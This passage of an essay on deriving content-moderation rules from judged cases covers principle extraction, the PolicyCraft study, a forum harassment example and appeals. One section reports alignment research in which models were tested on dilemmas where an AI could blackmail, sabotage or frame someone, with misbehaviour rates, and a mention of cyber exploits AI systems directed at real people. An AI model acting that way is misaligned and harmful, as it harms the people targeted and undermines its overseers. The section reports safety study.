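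The result also depends on who applies the principles, because a list doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues compared a model that read the whole list and reached its own verdict with a simple majority vote among the principles. The two methods gave the same verdict on 73 percent of pairs with the original principles and 78 percent with the improved ones. Models also interpreted individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about which answer it favoured only 72 to 73 percent of the time. When a single model repeated the task, its judgments matched about 80 percent of the time.

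The form of a written rule matters too. Suppose a forum has 29 principles and decides each case by which side most of them support. One sentence can state that method, but Clifford and colleagues prove that a flowchart that checks one principle at a time would need at least 16,384 end points. Someone who tried to write the forum's standard as a series of if-then clauses might wrongly conclude that it can't be written down.

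### The verdicts that principles miss

The extracted principles fail to reproduce about a third of the choices, but some of those choices were probably inconsistent. In the four language tasks mentioned earlier, annotators contradicted themselves on a quarter of pairs when they saw them again. If people do the same here and their slips are independent, each choice has about a 15 percent chance of being a slip, so even a perfect rule would match only about 85 percent of the choices.

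Another part of the gap may come from combining judgments from people with different tastes. Findeis and colleagues extracted a constitution for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each constitution helped a model match its own user's choices but worked poorly for the other user. This is weak evidence of stable personal standards, because the users had made only 9 and 12 choices and the researchers tested each constitution on the same choices it came from.

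To show that the principles miss a real pattern, researchers need a model that learns the pattern from the same verdicts. Kim and colleagues had such a model for Reddit removals, a classifier that used whole comments. It predicted removals better than the average scores of three-word fragments did, so the fragments evidently left out information that the classifier could use. But a list of scored phrases is a crude way to write down a standard, and full sentences might capture more of it.

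Principles that reproduce people's verdicts may not be the ones they followed. Some of the constitutions that Findeis and colleagues extracted favoured verbose or redundant answers, although few annotators would have chosen wordiness on purpose. Several lists of principles could also fit the same choices equally well. Extraction is therefore more useful for finding possible hidden criteria to investigate than for establishing why anyone reached a verdict. If a principle such as "remove posts with spelling mistakes" fitted moderators' verdicts, a platform would have good reason to look more closely, even if every moderator denied using it.

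### Drafting rules by arguing over cases

People can also use cases to write new rules. In Kuo and colleagues' PolicyCraft system, an organiser supplies a few draft rules and cases, and anyone in the community can add more. The person who adds a case to a rule records the outcome under the rule and, separately, votes on what the outcome should be. Other members vote too and can give their reasons. If the majority wants a different outcome from the one under the rule, a message suggests editing the rule. No message appears if most voters are unsure, because they need to discuss the case before anyone can fix the wording. Anyone who edits a rule must review how the new version applies to its related cases.

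These separate answers help people tell a badly worded rule from a disagreement about values. If all the members want to allow a post that the rule forbids, someone can rewrite the rule, but better wording won't resolve a disagreement over the post itself.

Kuo and colleagues tested PolicyCraft with 68 students in two university courses. The students spent three days writing rules on the use of generative AI in their coursework. Some students in each course, chosen at random, used the full system, and the others used a version without the tools for cases. In the table, a rule is well supported if votes in favour exceeded votes against by more than half the number of students in the group.

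| Group | Students | Rules written | Well-supported rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Course 1, without case tools | 22 | 31 | 7 (23%) |
| Course 1, with case tools | 20 | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Course 2, without case tools | 14 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Course 2, with case tools | 12 | 11 | 8 (73%) |

In the second course, the two groups wrote almost the same number of well-supported rules. The main difference was that the group with case tools wrote fewer unpopular ones. Students with the case tools also found it easier to understand why people disagreed. In one group, a student drafted a rule that allowed brainstorming with AI only if the ideas ultimately came from students. Another student added a case that the rule would forbid but that they thought it should allow. Other students agreed, and one rewrote the rule.

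The experiment had only four groups, and the full system included AI assistants that the other version lacked, so the benefits may not all come from discussing cases. Outside students who rated the finished rules showed no significant preference for either version's rules. Some found the rules from the full system clearer about which uses were acceptable, while one thought there might be too much for students and instructors to keep track of. Kuo and colleagues didn't test whether people would apply the rules consistently to new cases. Their results are stronger evidence that cases help a group agree on rules than that cases help it write rules people outside the group can use.

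### Revising a harassment rule

A small forum could follow a similar routine without special software. Suppose a neighbourhood forum starts with this rule for private messages:

*Remove any message to someone who has asked the sender to stop writing.*

The moderators have already decided two cases. They removed messages from a man who kept offering to return a neighbour's umbrella after she told him to stop, and they allowed insults between two friends who had never objected. The draft gives the right result in both.

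A landlord then reports a tenant who has written to him three times about a broken boiler, although he told her to stop. The draft rule would remove her messages, but the moderators vote to allow them and add the exception "unless the sender has a good reason to write". This protects the tenant, but when they check it against the earlier verdicts, they realise that the man could call returning an umbrella a good reason. They replace the exception with "unless the message asks for something the recipient owes the sender".

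| Case | Verdict | Draft | "Good reason" exception | "Owes the sender" exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted offers to return an umbrella | Remove | Remove | Unclear | Remove |
| Insults between friends | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Tenant's requests for a repair | Allow | Remove (wrong) | Allow | Allow |

The moderators could make this check only because they had kept the old cases. They may decide that the old verdict was wrong and the new rule is right. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "reflective equilibrium" for the result of adjusting principles and judgments to each other in this way until they agree.

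Teams that label data already revise their instructions similarly, usually after a pilot shows where annotators disagree. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that if annotators need training beyond the guidelines, the guidelines are deficient and should include what the training taught. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) develops a cycle in which a model labels texts, researchers evaluate the labels, and the guidelines are then refined. Revising guidelines should help with anything a trainer can explain in words, but it cannot make all training unnecessary, because people need some skill to apply any written rule.

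### Adding the reason

The moderators could also record why they sided with the tenant, for example that nobody should be able to escape an obligation by telling the other person to be quiet. Suppose her next message asks for the repair again and threatens to confront the landlord's children at school. The exception covers this message because it asks for something he owes her, but the recorded reason doesn't justify allowing it, since she can demand a repair without threatening anyone. A moderator who knows the reason can see that the exception needs another revision.

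Anthropic's researchers found that including reasons in training can change how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such responses reduced it to about 1 percent.

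The researchers achieved the same result with much less training material by using conversations quite unlike the tests. In these conversations, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the AI explained its recommendation. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than models trained on scenarios like the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before the training, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude more closely, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

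Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that explained different sets of intended values, then gave them identical training examples. The models could then adopt different values. This fits the philosophical point that the same verdicts are compatible with many rules, and suggests that an explanation can influence which rule a model learns.

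None of this research tested hate speech. People broadly agree that an AI should not blackmail anyone, but they disagree about what counts as hate speech and why. Teaching a model why a platform protects reclaimed slurs might help it recognise unfamiliar examples, but someone would still have to choose which reasons to teach. The experiments also don't completely separate the effect of giving reasons from that of other improvements, because rewriting a response can also make it clearer or more thoughtful.

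Anthropic has since been less optimistic about how far such training carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a December post from the company's team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly. Lindsey also mentioned cyber exploits that Claude and other AI systems had directed at real people and systems. The earlier and later assessments can both be right, since a method can work much better than its alternatives and still fail in many situations. A platform that adds reasons to its training data would therefore need to test the model on kinds of posts that the data didn't include.

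### What the person judged receives

Rules, examples and reasons also differ in what they offer someone whose message a moderator removes. That person may want advance notice of what was forbidden, the same treatment as others, and grounds for an appeal.

| What the forum provides | Notice beforehand | Consistency | Possible appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Good if the forum publishes it and its terms are clear | Good in clear cases, weaker where terms need judgment | "My message doesn't meet that condition" |
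| Judged examples | Limited to messages like the published ones | Good if moderators agree which cases are similar | "You allowed a message like mine" |
| Stated reasons | Little, unless the forum publishes them | Can guide unfamiliar cases, but moderators may weigh reasons differently | "That reason doesn't apply to me" |

The tenant benefits most from a written exception, because she can read it before contacting her landlord again. If the forum had only the original rule, she could cite an earlier verdict that favoured another tenant, but only if she knew about it. Forums often can't publish harassment cases in full without exposing the people involved, so they may have to change the details or invent similar cases, which can remove a fact that affected the verdict.

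Published principles give users less notice of how they will be judged if an AI model applies them. Clifford and colleagues found that models often differ on what a principle favours, so a platform could change the verdicts users receive by replacing its model, without changing its rules. It could catch some of these changes before they affected anyone by keeping a set of judged cases and running the new model on them.

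A stated reason helps with an appeal only if changing the reason could change the decision. If a model writes an explanation after reaching its verdict, or a platform cites a principle that just happens to fit past verdicts, a user might refute the reason and still lose the appeal. Moderators can prevent this by committing to the reason they give. If the tenant then shows that it doesn't apply to her, they restore her message or give another reason that she can challenge.
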